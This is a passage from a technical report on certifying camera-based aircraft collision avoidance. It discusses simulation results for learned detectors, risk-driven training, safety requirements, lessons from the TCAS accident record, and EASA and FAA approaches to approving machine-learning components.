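Each encounter lasts 50 seconds, and the aircraft would be closest after 40 seconds. Both fly in straight lines at constant horizontal speed until the avoidance logic changes the ownship's vertical rate. At each step, X-Plane renders the view from the ownship's current position and the detector searches it. Smyers and colleagues ran 30 encounters for each of 288 combinations of cloud, region, time of day and aircraft type, 8,640 in total.

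### Better recall, more near collisions

| Measure | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on test images | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Recall on test images | 0.907 | 0.928 |
| Mean average precision | 0.866 | 0.764 |
| Encounters ending in a near mid-air collision | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Share of time with an advisory | 18.7% | 19.1% |

The detector with higher recall missed fewer aircraft in the test images but had about 190 more near mid-air collisions in the simulated encounters. An engineer who chose by recall would therefore have picked the worse detector for collision avoidance. The other detector had higher mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across many confidence thresholds.

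Results for individual conditions also show that test scores predict safety only loosely. The baseline missed 8 per cent of aircraft under overcast cloud and 15 per cent under stratus, yet the rates of near mid-air collision were almost equal, at 13.8 and 14.2 per cent. It missed only 1.2 per cent of Boeing 737s, compared with 10.3 per cent of King Airs, but 14.1 per cent of encounters with 737s ended in a near mid-air collision, compared with 13.2 per cent for King Airs. With 2,880 encounters for each aircraft type, that last difference could easily be chance, but the rate for 737s was not clearly lower even though the detector found almost all of them in the test images.

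The published results do not include a run with a perfect detector, which would show how many of the near mid-air collisions are due to detector errors and how many would happen anyway because of the avoidance logic or the encounter geometry. The sample is also too small to compare particular combinations of conditions. Thirty encounters produce about four near mid-air collisions, so a combination with twice the average risk could have a near-average count by chance.

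### What AVOIDDS cannot test

Because the simulator gets a detected intruder's location by interrogation, the avoidance logic never receives a wrong position. Together with the design of the encounters, this determines which of the seven unsafe control actions from the worked analysis can occur:

| Unsafe control action | Can it occur in AVOIDDS? |
|---|---|
| No advisory on a collision course | Yes, if the detector keeps missing the intruder |
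| Climb towards an intruder above | Not because of a position error |
| Advisory when no intruder is a threat | No, because every encounter contains a threat |
| First advisory too late | Yes, if the first detection comes late |
| "Clear of conflict" during a manoeuvre | Yes, but recovery is unrealistically easy |
| Pilot responds late | No, because there is no pilot |
| Pilot descends towards terrain | No, because the simulator counts only near mid-air collisions |

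In AVOIDDS, one new detection restores a lost intruder's exact position and motion. A real camera system would have to estimate the intruder's motion again over several images while the two aircraft kept getting closer. AVOIDDS therefore probably underestimates the danger of losing an intruder during a manoeuvre.

False detections could improve the results. Smyers and colleagues do not describe a check that the box is on the intruder. If there was none, a box on a cloud would trigger the same interrogation and give the logic the intruder's true location.

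The simulator also can't show collisions that avoidance causes, because every encounter in it would end in a near mid-air collision without avoidance. ViSafe's simulation has the same limitation. The 48 collisions that avoidance caused in Prime Air's results all came from encounters that would otherwise have been harmless, which the other two simulations leave out.

### Training a detector to avoid costly errors

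If some misses matter much more than others, developers can train the detector to avoid those in particular. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, start by calculating the severity of each possible error. They replace the detector with a simple model that either detects or misses the intruder, with a probability that depends on the relative altitude and the time left. They define the severity of an encounter as 150 m minus the vertical separation at the moment the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so closer passes are rated as more severe.

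Let $Z(s,\varepsilon)$ be the future cost if the detector makes error $\varepsilon$ in state $s$ and then makes errors at its usual rate. This cost is uncertain because later errors and movements are random. The risk function summarises it as

$$\rho_\alpha(s,\varepsilon) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z(s,\varepsilon)]$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it is the average of the worst tenth. With $\alpha = 0$, it is the ordinary average, and it approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Dynamic programming, which also produces the ACAS X table, calculates the distribution of costs.

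Corso and colleagues also tried the method on a simpler problem, in which a motor must keep a pendulum upright using camera images. Performance deteriorated when $\alpha$ was too high. They suggest that if the calculation includes only the worst case, there may be no state in which accurate perception can prevent failure, so training does not reward accuracy. STPA's worst-case assumption creates the same difficulty for a camera-only system, because it makes every detector look equally unsafe.

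The risk function enters the training through the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The detector outputs a confidence $\hat p$ that an aircraft is present. If $\mathcal L$ is the usual loss, the new one is

$$\mathcal L_R = \mathcal L + \lambda\left[\hat p\,\rho_\alpha(s,0) + (1-\hat p)\,\rho_\alpha(s,1)\right]$$

where $\varepsilon = 0$ is a detection, $\varepsilon = 1$ is a miss, and $\lambda$ sets how much the risk counts. Raising $\hat p$ reduces the term in brackets at a rate of $\rho_\alpha(s,1) - \rho_\alpha(s,0)$, the extra risk of a miss. Training therefore pushes the confidence up most strongly where missing the intruder would be most dangerous.

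The same difference guides the choice of training images. Corso and colleagues generate more images of states in which it is large, which are those with just enough time left to avoid a collision. Suppose the intruder is level with the ownship, which climbs at 8 m per second and needs 50 m of separation. A miss with 20 seconds left does little harm because there are more chances to detect the intruder. With seven seconds left, a one-second delay reduces the height gained from 56 m to 48 m, which is no longer enough. With three seconds left, detecting the intruder cannot prevent the near mid-air collision. (The example ignores the time the aircraft takes to reach its climb rate.)

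To test the method, Corso and colleagues trained four versions of a detector, each three times on 10,000 images, and ran them through 1,000 encounters. Changing the loss alone helped slightly. Changing the images reduced near mid-air collisions by 33 per cent, and doing both reduced them by 37 per cent. The detector found more of the aircraft that mattered for avoiding collisions, although its recall on a separate set of images rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and its precision from 0.78 to 0.79.

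The method helps an STPA analyst by ranking contexts by risk, which STPA does not do. For example, the analyst may list "the detector misses the intruder" as a single cause, but the risk from a miss varies greatly with the time left to avoid a collision.

A better detector might gain less than the 37 per cent figure suggests, because the baseline finds only 38 per cent of aircraft and so has plenty of room for improvement. Corso and colleagues also assume that false detections cannot cause a collision. That is true in a simulation with one intruder and no terrain, but the worked analysis lists an unsafe control action in which a false detection could cause one. Their simulation, which AVOIDDS later expanded on, also obtains the intruder's location by interrogation, so the training does not account for position errors.

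### From a constraint to a detector requirement

The worked analysis rejected the constraint that the detector must declare every intruder on a collision course, because no detector meets it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, offer a way to replace it with a number. They describe a detector by a list of performance characteristics, $\eta$, such as its field of view and its detection rate at each distance. The probability of failure is

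$$P_{\text{fail}}(\eta) = \text{probability that an encounter violates the safety rule, given } \eta$$

and the safe set contains every combination for which this probability is below a chosen limit $\gamma$:

$$I = \{\eta : P_{\text{fail}}(\eta) < \gamma\}$$

In the collision avoidance example, $\eta$ has three numbers. One is the horizontal field of view, $h_{\text{fov}}$. The other two, $x_0$ and $y_0$, define a straight line for the probability of detecting an intruder at range $r$:

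$$P_{\text{detect}}(r) = y_0 - \frac{y_0}{x_0}r \quad \text{for } 200 < r < 1000 \text{ m}$$

The model assumes no detections outside those distances. It is meant to be pessimistic, with the line at or below the real detector's performance. In a check on 200 encounters, simulations using the lines had more near mid-air collisions than those using the real detectors, but showed the same trends in safety. Because the model cuts off at 1,000 m, it can't represent the slow-pilot system in the worked analysis, which has to detect the intruder at 1,412 m.

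The obvious way to find the safe set is to test every combination on a grid. Katz and colleagues did this for all 3,528 grid points, simulating 10,000 encounters at each, or about 35 million in total. They wanted a reference answer to compare against when they then looked for a method that needed less computation.

Their method, smoothing bandits, is named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and the problem of a gambler choosing which of many to play next. Each grid point is a machine, and each play is one simulated encounter. After $p$ safe encounters and $q$ failures at a point, the algorithm models the chance of a safe encounter there with a Beta$(1+p,\,1+q)$ distribution, which narrows as results accumulate. It accepts the point as safe once there is a 95 per cent probability that $P_{\text{fail}}$ is below $\gamma$. It then runs its remaining encounters at other points that are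 likely to be safe or that it has hardly tried.

The smoothing uses results at each point to help estimate the failure probability at neighbouring points, because detectors with nearly the same characteristics should be about equally safe. Ten successes at one point count as a smaller number of successes at the next. The algorithm also learns how much weight to give neighbouring results. It gives them less weight where the failure probability changes abruptly, because a success at one point is then weak evidence about the next.

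On the pendulum problem, smoothing bandits identified most of the safe set in 500 runs, compared with 4.41 million for the full grid. On collision avoidance, the version that learns how widely to share results between nearby points was the most efficient of the methods tested, and at least 95 per cent of the points it accepted were safe.

If the safe set included a detector with $x_0 = 2000$, $y_0 = 1$ and a 60-degree field of view, the requirement would be to find at least 75 per cent of aircraft at 500 m and 50 per cent at 1,000 m across that field of view. The line sets the minimum at other distances. A test team can check this by sorting its images by distance. Existing scores may be too coarse for this. The AVOIDDS baseline's recall of 0.818 covers everything beyond 500 m, so it could hide a failure at 1,000 m.

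The limit in this demonstration, $\gamma = 0.3$, is far too lenient for a real aircraft because almost three in ten encounters on a collision course could end in a near mid-air collision. A stricter limit requires more simulation. Without shared results, accepting a point takes eight encounters with no failures at $\gamma = 0.3$ and about 3,000 at $\gamma = 0.001$.

### When misses share a cause

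Another weakness of the detection line is that it depends only on distance. Two detectors with the same recall at every distance get the same rating, even if one misses scattered frames and the other misses whole encounters.

Suppose a detector finds the intruder in 70 per cent of frames, and the system has five frames in which to act. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is

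$$0.3^5 = 0.00243$$

or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that glare blinds the detector throughout 10 per cent of encounters. If $g$ is the share of encounters with glare and $d$ is the detection rate in the others, the chance of missing all $n$ frames is

$$P(\text{all missed}) = g + (1-g)(1-d)^n$$

For the average to stay at 70 per cent, the detector must find the intruder in 77.8 per cent of frames without glare. The chance of missing all five is then 10.05 per cent, about 41 times as high as before, although recall is unchanged. Neither more frames nor perfect detection in the other encounters could bring it below 10 per cent.

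The glare example is invented, but ViSafe's results below the horizon show the same effect in practice. Its overall failure rate of 51 per cent combines encounters above and below the horizon and does not describe either group. Simulations that render images can reproduce correlated misses, because the cloud, sunlight and aircraft type stay the same during an encounter. Simulations that draw each detection at random from a rate for that distance omit this correlation unless someone adds it. Prime Air's model uses such a rate, so its risk ratios may be too low if the real detector tends to miss the same intruder repeatedly.

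*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026), which is not about aircraft, tests software that wrongly assumes perception errors are independent. A hidden event, like the glare, causes several errors at once, but the software is given only the correct error rate for each output separately. Software that used a single best estimate failed. A more cautious version that kept a set of possible states stayed reliable, but the set grew to up to 4.6 times the size needed when the software accounts for the correlation. In collision avoidance, a larger set would presumably mean earlier or more frequent manoeuvres.

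A better test would record how long each run of misses lasts. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. A run of 14 misses would be extremely rare if they were independent, but something that hides the car could cause such a run every time. The requirement must therefore limit the length of a run of misses as well as the average miss rate.

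The safe set could account for glare by adding $g$, the fraction of encounters in which glare blinds the detector, to the detector's characteristics. If every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision without avoidance, $P_{\text{fail}}$ can't be lower than $g$. A detector that glare blinds in 10 per cent of encounters could still meet a $P_{\text{fail}}$ limit of 0.3, but no improvement in its other characteristics would let it meet a limit of 0.05. Meeting that limit would require a second sensor that glare does not affect.

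Trackers create a related problem for risk-driven training. Corso and colleagues assume that each error depends only on the current state, which they acknowledge limits the method's use with systems that filter several frames together. Katz's 2023 defence lists dependence on history as future work.

### What the simulations leave out

The five experiments make different simplifications:

| Experiment | Source of detector errors | Position given to the logic | Intruder's path | What counts as a failure |
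|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyers and colleagues | Rendered images | Exact | Straight | Within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically |
| Corso and colleagues | Rendered images | Exact | Straight | Within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically |
| Katz and colleagues (2023) | Detection rate by distance | Exact | Straight | Near mid-air collision |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Rendered images | Estimated from images | Straight | Within a set horizontal distance |
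| Callari and colleagues | Statistics of the real detector | Includes simulated errors | Based mostly on real traffic | Within 7 m horizontally and 3.5 m vertically (17.5 m in any direction for balloons) |

The failure rates are not comparable, because an encounter that counts as a near mid-air collision in AVOIDDS could count as a miss by a wide margin in Prime Air's simulation. Each rate also applies only once an encounter has begun, so estimating the risk per flight hour would require multiplying the rate by the number of such encounters per flight hour.

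Aircraft may be easier or harder to detect in rendered images than in real ones. Smyers and colleagues call X-Plane photorealistic but say that the gap between simulation and reality needs more study. A detector could rely on a feature of the simulator's images, such as unusually sharp edges around aircraft, that real images lack. Prime Air avoids rendering by using its detector's measured performance, but those measurements can reflect only the conditions the company tested.

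Straight paths make tracking and prediction easier. ViSafe's filters assume that the intruder keeps a constant velocity, and the simulated intruder always does, so the experiments don't test that assumption. Callari and colleagues point out that patrol helicopters and hobbyists' paramotors, which fly at low altitude, turn more often than aircraft cruising at higher altitude. If the intruder turns just after the drone commits to a manoeuvre, the chosen direction could become wrong even if the detector had located the intruder perfectly.

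AVOIDDS has no fog or birds, two factors that the Southampton desk analysis proposed, so simulating more encounters would provide no evidence about either. If an omitted condition makes the detector fail in 1 per cent of real encounters on a collision course, and the failure rate in simulation is 0.1 per cent, the true rate is about 1.1 per cent, or 11 times the simulated rate.

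## Service experience and certification

Aircraft in service encounter conditions that simulations leave out. Airliners have carried TCAS for three decades, while learned detectors have no comparable public record yet. The TCAS record shows how the parts of the control loop other than detection go wrong, and a camera-based system would also depend on avoidance logic, pilots and air traffic controllers. The record can't be used to estimate how often a camera would miss a glider, because TCAS finds other aircraft through their transponders.

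### The TCAS safety record

Katz and colleagues estimate the mid-air collision rate for jet transports at about one in every 650 million flight hours. The rate has fallen by a factor of nearly a hundred since 1970, while flying hours have grown eightfold to 75 million a year. At that rate, one collision would occur roughly every nine years, and the January 2025 collision over Washington came nine years after the previous one. Better air traffic control and training explain part of the fall, so the rate alone cannot show how much TCAS contributed.

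Simulation isolates the effect of TCAS better, though it depends on assumptions about pilots. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews follow their advisories. Two independent safeguards would achieve roughly the same reduction, a factor of 64. Two aircraft with the same learned detector would probably gain less, since they share its weaknesses.

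Nobody could demonstrate such a low collision rate by flying a new system and counting collisions. If collisions happen at random at a steady rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $T$ is about $3/\lambda$. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 650 million hours would therefore take 1.95 billion hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet flying. General aviation in the United States has a much higher rate, about one collision every 4 million hours, but demonstrating even that rate would take 12 million hours without a collision.

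### Needless advisories

The chronic complaint about TCAS is that it gives nuisance alerts. In STPA's terms, a nuisance alert is a command that is unsafe because the system gives it. Katz and colleagues explain that the designers built the logic around the traffic of the 1990s, and that nuisance alerts became common as traffic grew denser. They are a particular problem near busy airports, where pilots often keep apart by sight and pass closer than the logic allows for.

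*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report on the Washington accident, describes another source of these alerts. When a crew climbs quickly, intending to level off 1,000 ft below another aircraft, TCAS projects the climb past that altitude and may issue an advisory to the aircraft above.

The track is correct in both situations, but the process model does not include the pilot's intention to level off, or the fact that one pilot can see the other aircraft. A camera-based system with a perfect detector and the same logic would issue the same needless advisories.

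### Überlingen

In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend when their TCAS advisory was to climb. According to the German accident report, the controller first gave the instruction about seven seconds before the advisory and repeated it afterwards. In STPA, the repeated instruction is a control action that was unsafe to provide, because an opposite advisory was already in force. The crew's descent after the advisory is the same type of unsafe control action. TCAS advisories direct the two aircraft in opposite vertical directions, so a crew who do the opposite of their advisory move the same way as the other aircraft, which is usually more dangerous than doing nothing.

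Pilots' procedures now give advisories priority over air traffic control instructions. Controllers must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once they learn it is responding to an advisory. They may not learn this for several seconds, so the constraint on the pilot matters more than the one on the controller.

### Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 278 ft above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's TCAS had tracked the helicopter and, about 19 seconds before the collision, issued a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look for another aircraft. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because TCAS withholds those instructions below 900 ft above the ground during a descent and below 1,100 ft during a climb. (Both limits are well above the 500 ft in Leveson's 2004 analysis.)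 The crew's training did not allow them to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

The NTSB does not use STPA's categories, so the classification below is an interpretation of its findings.

| Source of the command | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The jet's TCAS | Gave no climb or descend advisory while the two aircraft converged | Not given |
| Tower controller | Approved the helicopter crew's request to keep clear by sight when they had not identified the jet | Given |
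| Tower controller | Gave neither crew a safety alert | Not given |
| Tower controller | Told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but another radio transmission blocked those words | A safe command that did not arrive |

The missing advisory was deliberate. The NTSB presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes the altitude limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limits, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart were triggering advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody adjusted the limits. An STPA would list the missing advisory whether or not it was intended, so someone would at least have to write down the reason for it. The analysis alone would not ensure that anyone revisited that reason when transponders improved.

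For the NTSB, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment. Allowing TCAS to issue advisories down to 300 ft cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 65 per cent. ACAS Xa with the same lower limit cut it by more than 90 per cent. With its present limits, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but would still not have given an instruction to climb or descend. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction within five seconds. The simulation covers only this encounter, so it cannot show how many needless advisories a lower limit would cause on ordinary landings. The NTSB recommended that the FAA study whether lower limits are feasible.

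The altitude limits were only a contributing factor. The NTSB placed most of the blame on a helicopter route that ran close to a runway approach, and on air traffic control's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the jet in sight without having positively identified it. From the jet, city lights made the helicopter hard to pick out until about ten seconds before impact, and it barely moved in the crew's view. A camera on the jet would have had to detect the helicopter against the same lights.

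### How ACAS X gained acceptance

ACAS X is the closest precedent for approving avoidance logic that engineers did not write as rules. To test it on realistic encounters, its developers built encounter models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The models use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on others, such as how speed depends on altitude. One network samples the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another determines how they move from moment to moment.

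Monte Carlo simulation then runs the system through a large number of encounters drawn at random from the model. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near mid-air collision, an ordinary sample would have to contain billions of encounters. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous encounters more often and then correcting for it:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

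Here $I_i$ is 1 if encounter $x_i$ ends in a near mid-air collision and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the encounter's probability under the original model, and $q$ is its probability under the biased one. An encounter that is a thousand times as likely under the biased model therefore has a weight of 1/1000.

Engineers use stress testing to find failures rather than estimate their frequency. They can set up difficult encounters by hand or use adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning program searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Unlike either approach, formal methods cover every case under stated assumptions. For instance, a verification tool can check that a neural network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below.

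The developers of ACAS Xa also flew 279 scripted encounters in two flight-test campaigns. The aircraft always stayed well apart for safety, so the developers could use the flights to check the simulations and gather pilots' opinions, but not to demonstrate a low collision rate. A nine-month trial in ordinary operations across the United States then led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracker. Tuning the ACAS X logic took 15 months of alternating simulation and adjustment.

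Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots, air traffic controllers and operators reviewed the results as they came in. The standard for ACAS Xa was complete in 2018, and European rules recognised it in March 2025. The NTSB found in January 2026 that nobody had yet deployed an operational ACAS Xa system, so the evidence for its safety still comes from simulation and trials. In FAA studies that the NTSB cites, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and issued 65 per cent fewer alerts.

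A camera-based system would need all of this, plus a model of what the detector reports in each encounter. An encounter model supplies the paths of the aircraft but not the clouds, the sun or the ground behind them.

### What the validation left thin

Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), reports that even with transponders, ACAS validation has treated sensor errors and pilots in little detail. Validation studies usually simulated each encounter once without sensor errors, then added a random altimeter error to the final vertical separation. This assumes that the error would not have changed the advisories.

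Stroeve put the sensor errors inside the simulation loop, where they can change the advisories. Adding noise to the final separation would miss this effect. In one ACAS Xa encounter, both aircraft are descending and only one pilot responds. Without sensor errors, the logic first issues that pilot an advisory to keep descending, then reverses it to a climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically. In some runs with errors, the logic advises a faster descent instead of a climb, and the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision.

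Across four sets of 50,000 encounters, the usual shortcut mostly underestimated the probability of a near mid-air collision:

| Type of encounter | Increase for TCAS with altimeter errors in the loop | Increase for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

These increases do not predict accident rates, because they are relative and Stroeve did not weight the encounters by how often they occur. ACAS Xa had a considerably lower underlying risk than TCAS in most of these sets. Stroeve suggests that the correction may be larger for ACAS Xa because its developers tuned it too closely to simulations that used the shortcut. This possibility is a good reason for an authority to test a system with different models from those its designers used.

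Pilots' responses affected the outcome more than sensor errors did, and usually more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. In one example, the aircraft passed 450 ft apart when one of the two pilots ignored the advisories, but had a near mid-air collision when the same pilot responded late, just as the logic was reversing both advisories. A late response can therefore be more dangerous than none, and an analyst who merges the STPA entries for late and missing responses would lose this scenario.

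Stroeve also simulated ACAS Xu's guidance for keeping drones well apart before a collision threatens. In one encounter, two drones converge at 45 degrees at the same speed, and a remote pilot follows the guidance with a 12-second delay. The pilot's drone repeatedly turns away and back but never gets past the other one. Following the guidance more faithfully does not help. This behavior resembles a command that lasts too long.

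The altimeter errors in these simulations were modest, with a combined standard deviation of 76 ft for the two aircraft. A camera's position errors can be much larger, and they can persist for the same reasons its missed detections do. Adding them after the simulation has finished would be even less justified than it is for altimeter errors.

### What regulators ask of a learned detector

Aviation authorities normally expect engineers to trace each line of software to a requirement and to show that their tests exercise all the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this doesn't work for a neural network. Engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, and a single input can exercise the whole network, so one test can achieve full coverage.

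The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training and the trained model. The left column of the table below follows Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of EASA's earlier concept papers, and the right column applies it to an aircraft detector.

| What EASA asks for | What it could mean for the detector |
|---|---|
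| Data that suit the intended operations, with no critical gaps | Images of gliders and ultralights, if the aircraft will fly among them |
| Suitable performance measures, tested on independent data | Detection rate by distance, and the length of each dropout |
| A numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data | A maximum miss rate in service, with a stated confidence |
| Stable behaviour under noise and unusual conditions | Tests with glare, rain on the lens and vibration |
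| No loss of performance when the model moves to the aircraft's computer | The same boxes from the drone's hardware as from the training machines |
| Outputs that users can understand, and recorded data | A display that separates "no traffic" from "camera blinded", and stored images from each encounter |

STPA helps most with the performance measures. The false "clear of conflict" in the worked analysis, for example, is the reason to measure dropouts. It helps much less with the limit on new data. One simple limit of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

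$$m \le \hat m + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat m$ is the miss rate on $n$ independent test images, and $m$ is the true rate for images drawn in the same way. The AVOIDDS baseline missed 9.3 per cent of aircraft in 7,200 test images, so with 95 per cent confidence its true miss rate is at most 10.7 per cent. This bound applies only to more AVOIDDS images. It does not limit the miss rate for gliders, and it assumes independent images, which successive frames from a real encounter are not.

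Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude learned components at levels A and B, and will accept only models trained on labelled data before they enter service. Aircraft detectors usually meet the training condition, but a system that can steer an aircraft into another one would probably need level A or B.

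These European requirements are not yet settled. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07, along with a "Proposed Issue 03" of its concept paper.

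The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" models, which keep changing in service, and starts with the learned ones. An applicant with a new technology agrees with the FAA on what evidence will count, and an "issue paper" records the agreement. For a learned detector, this evidence would include the conditions it can operate in, the source of its training data and its test results. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes both agencies as still developing their guidance.

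Industry is writing a common standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That same month, a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's page for the working group listed the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An applicant could not treat the draft as settled guidance, and even a published standard counts towards approval only once an authority recognises it.

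### STPA beside ARP4761A

Civil aircraft makers generally assess safety by following ARP4761A, a 2023 SAE guideline. They list the ways each function could fail, classify each failure by severity, and use methods such as fault trees to show that serious failures are rare enough. They also look for single causes that could defeat several safeguards at once. The severity classes help set the assurance levels for software.

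ARP4761A does not include STPA among its methods, and an applicant can complete the assessment without it. STPA results can serve as supporting evidence but cannot replace the probability estimates, because STPA does not produce any. SAE J3307, the STPA standard, does not require anyone to use STPA either.

A learned detector gives applicants a good reason to use STPA even where it isn't required. Suppose a camera fails without warning once in 100,000 flight hours, so that an hour into a flight there is about a 1 in 100,000 chance that it has failed. If the detector misses one intruder in a hundred for the whole encounter, it is about a thousand times as likely as a failed camera to cause a missing advisory. A fault tree that contained only equipment failures would leave out nearly all of this risk.

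STPA would include the missed intruder in the analysis and trace its effects on the advisory and the pilot. The resulting constraints, such as keeping an advisory after the track disappears, can then become part of the system's safety requirements. The miss rate has to come from tests, and it goes back into the ARP4761A assessment. An applicant who left out the miss rate because the detector was working as built would defeat the purpose of a failure analysis, even while meeting its literal terms.

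### Has anyone certified a camera-based system?

No civil aviation authority is known to have certified a camera-based collision avoidance system with a learned detector as of late 2026. An authority can still permit a particular drone service by limiting where and how the drones fly, without approving the detector for general use. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers had applied to EASA for approval of systems with AI and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but they do not mention a collision avoidance camera among these systems.

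The most concrete American precedent is a much simpler system, a small neural network that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA agreed on a way to show that the network complies and recorded it in an approved issue paper. Collins chose this function because it was low-risk (level D) and because the pilot decides whether to take the advice. The network does not process images, and a poor recommendation would presumably waste fuel.

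A camera system could also start as a display that points out traffic to a pilot who is still looking outside. A missed aircraft would then matter less, and the system might qualify for a lower assurance level. This holds only if pilots keep searching the sky as carefully as before, which the developers would have to check in service.
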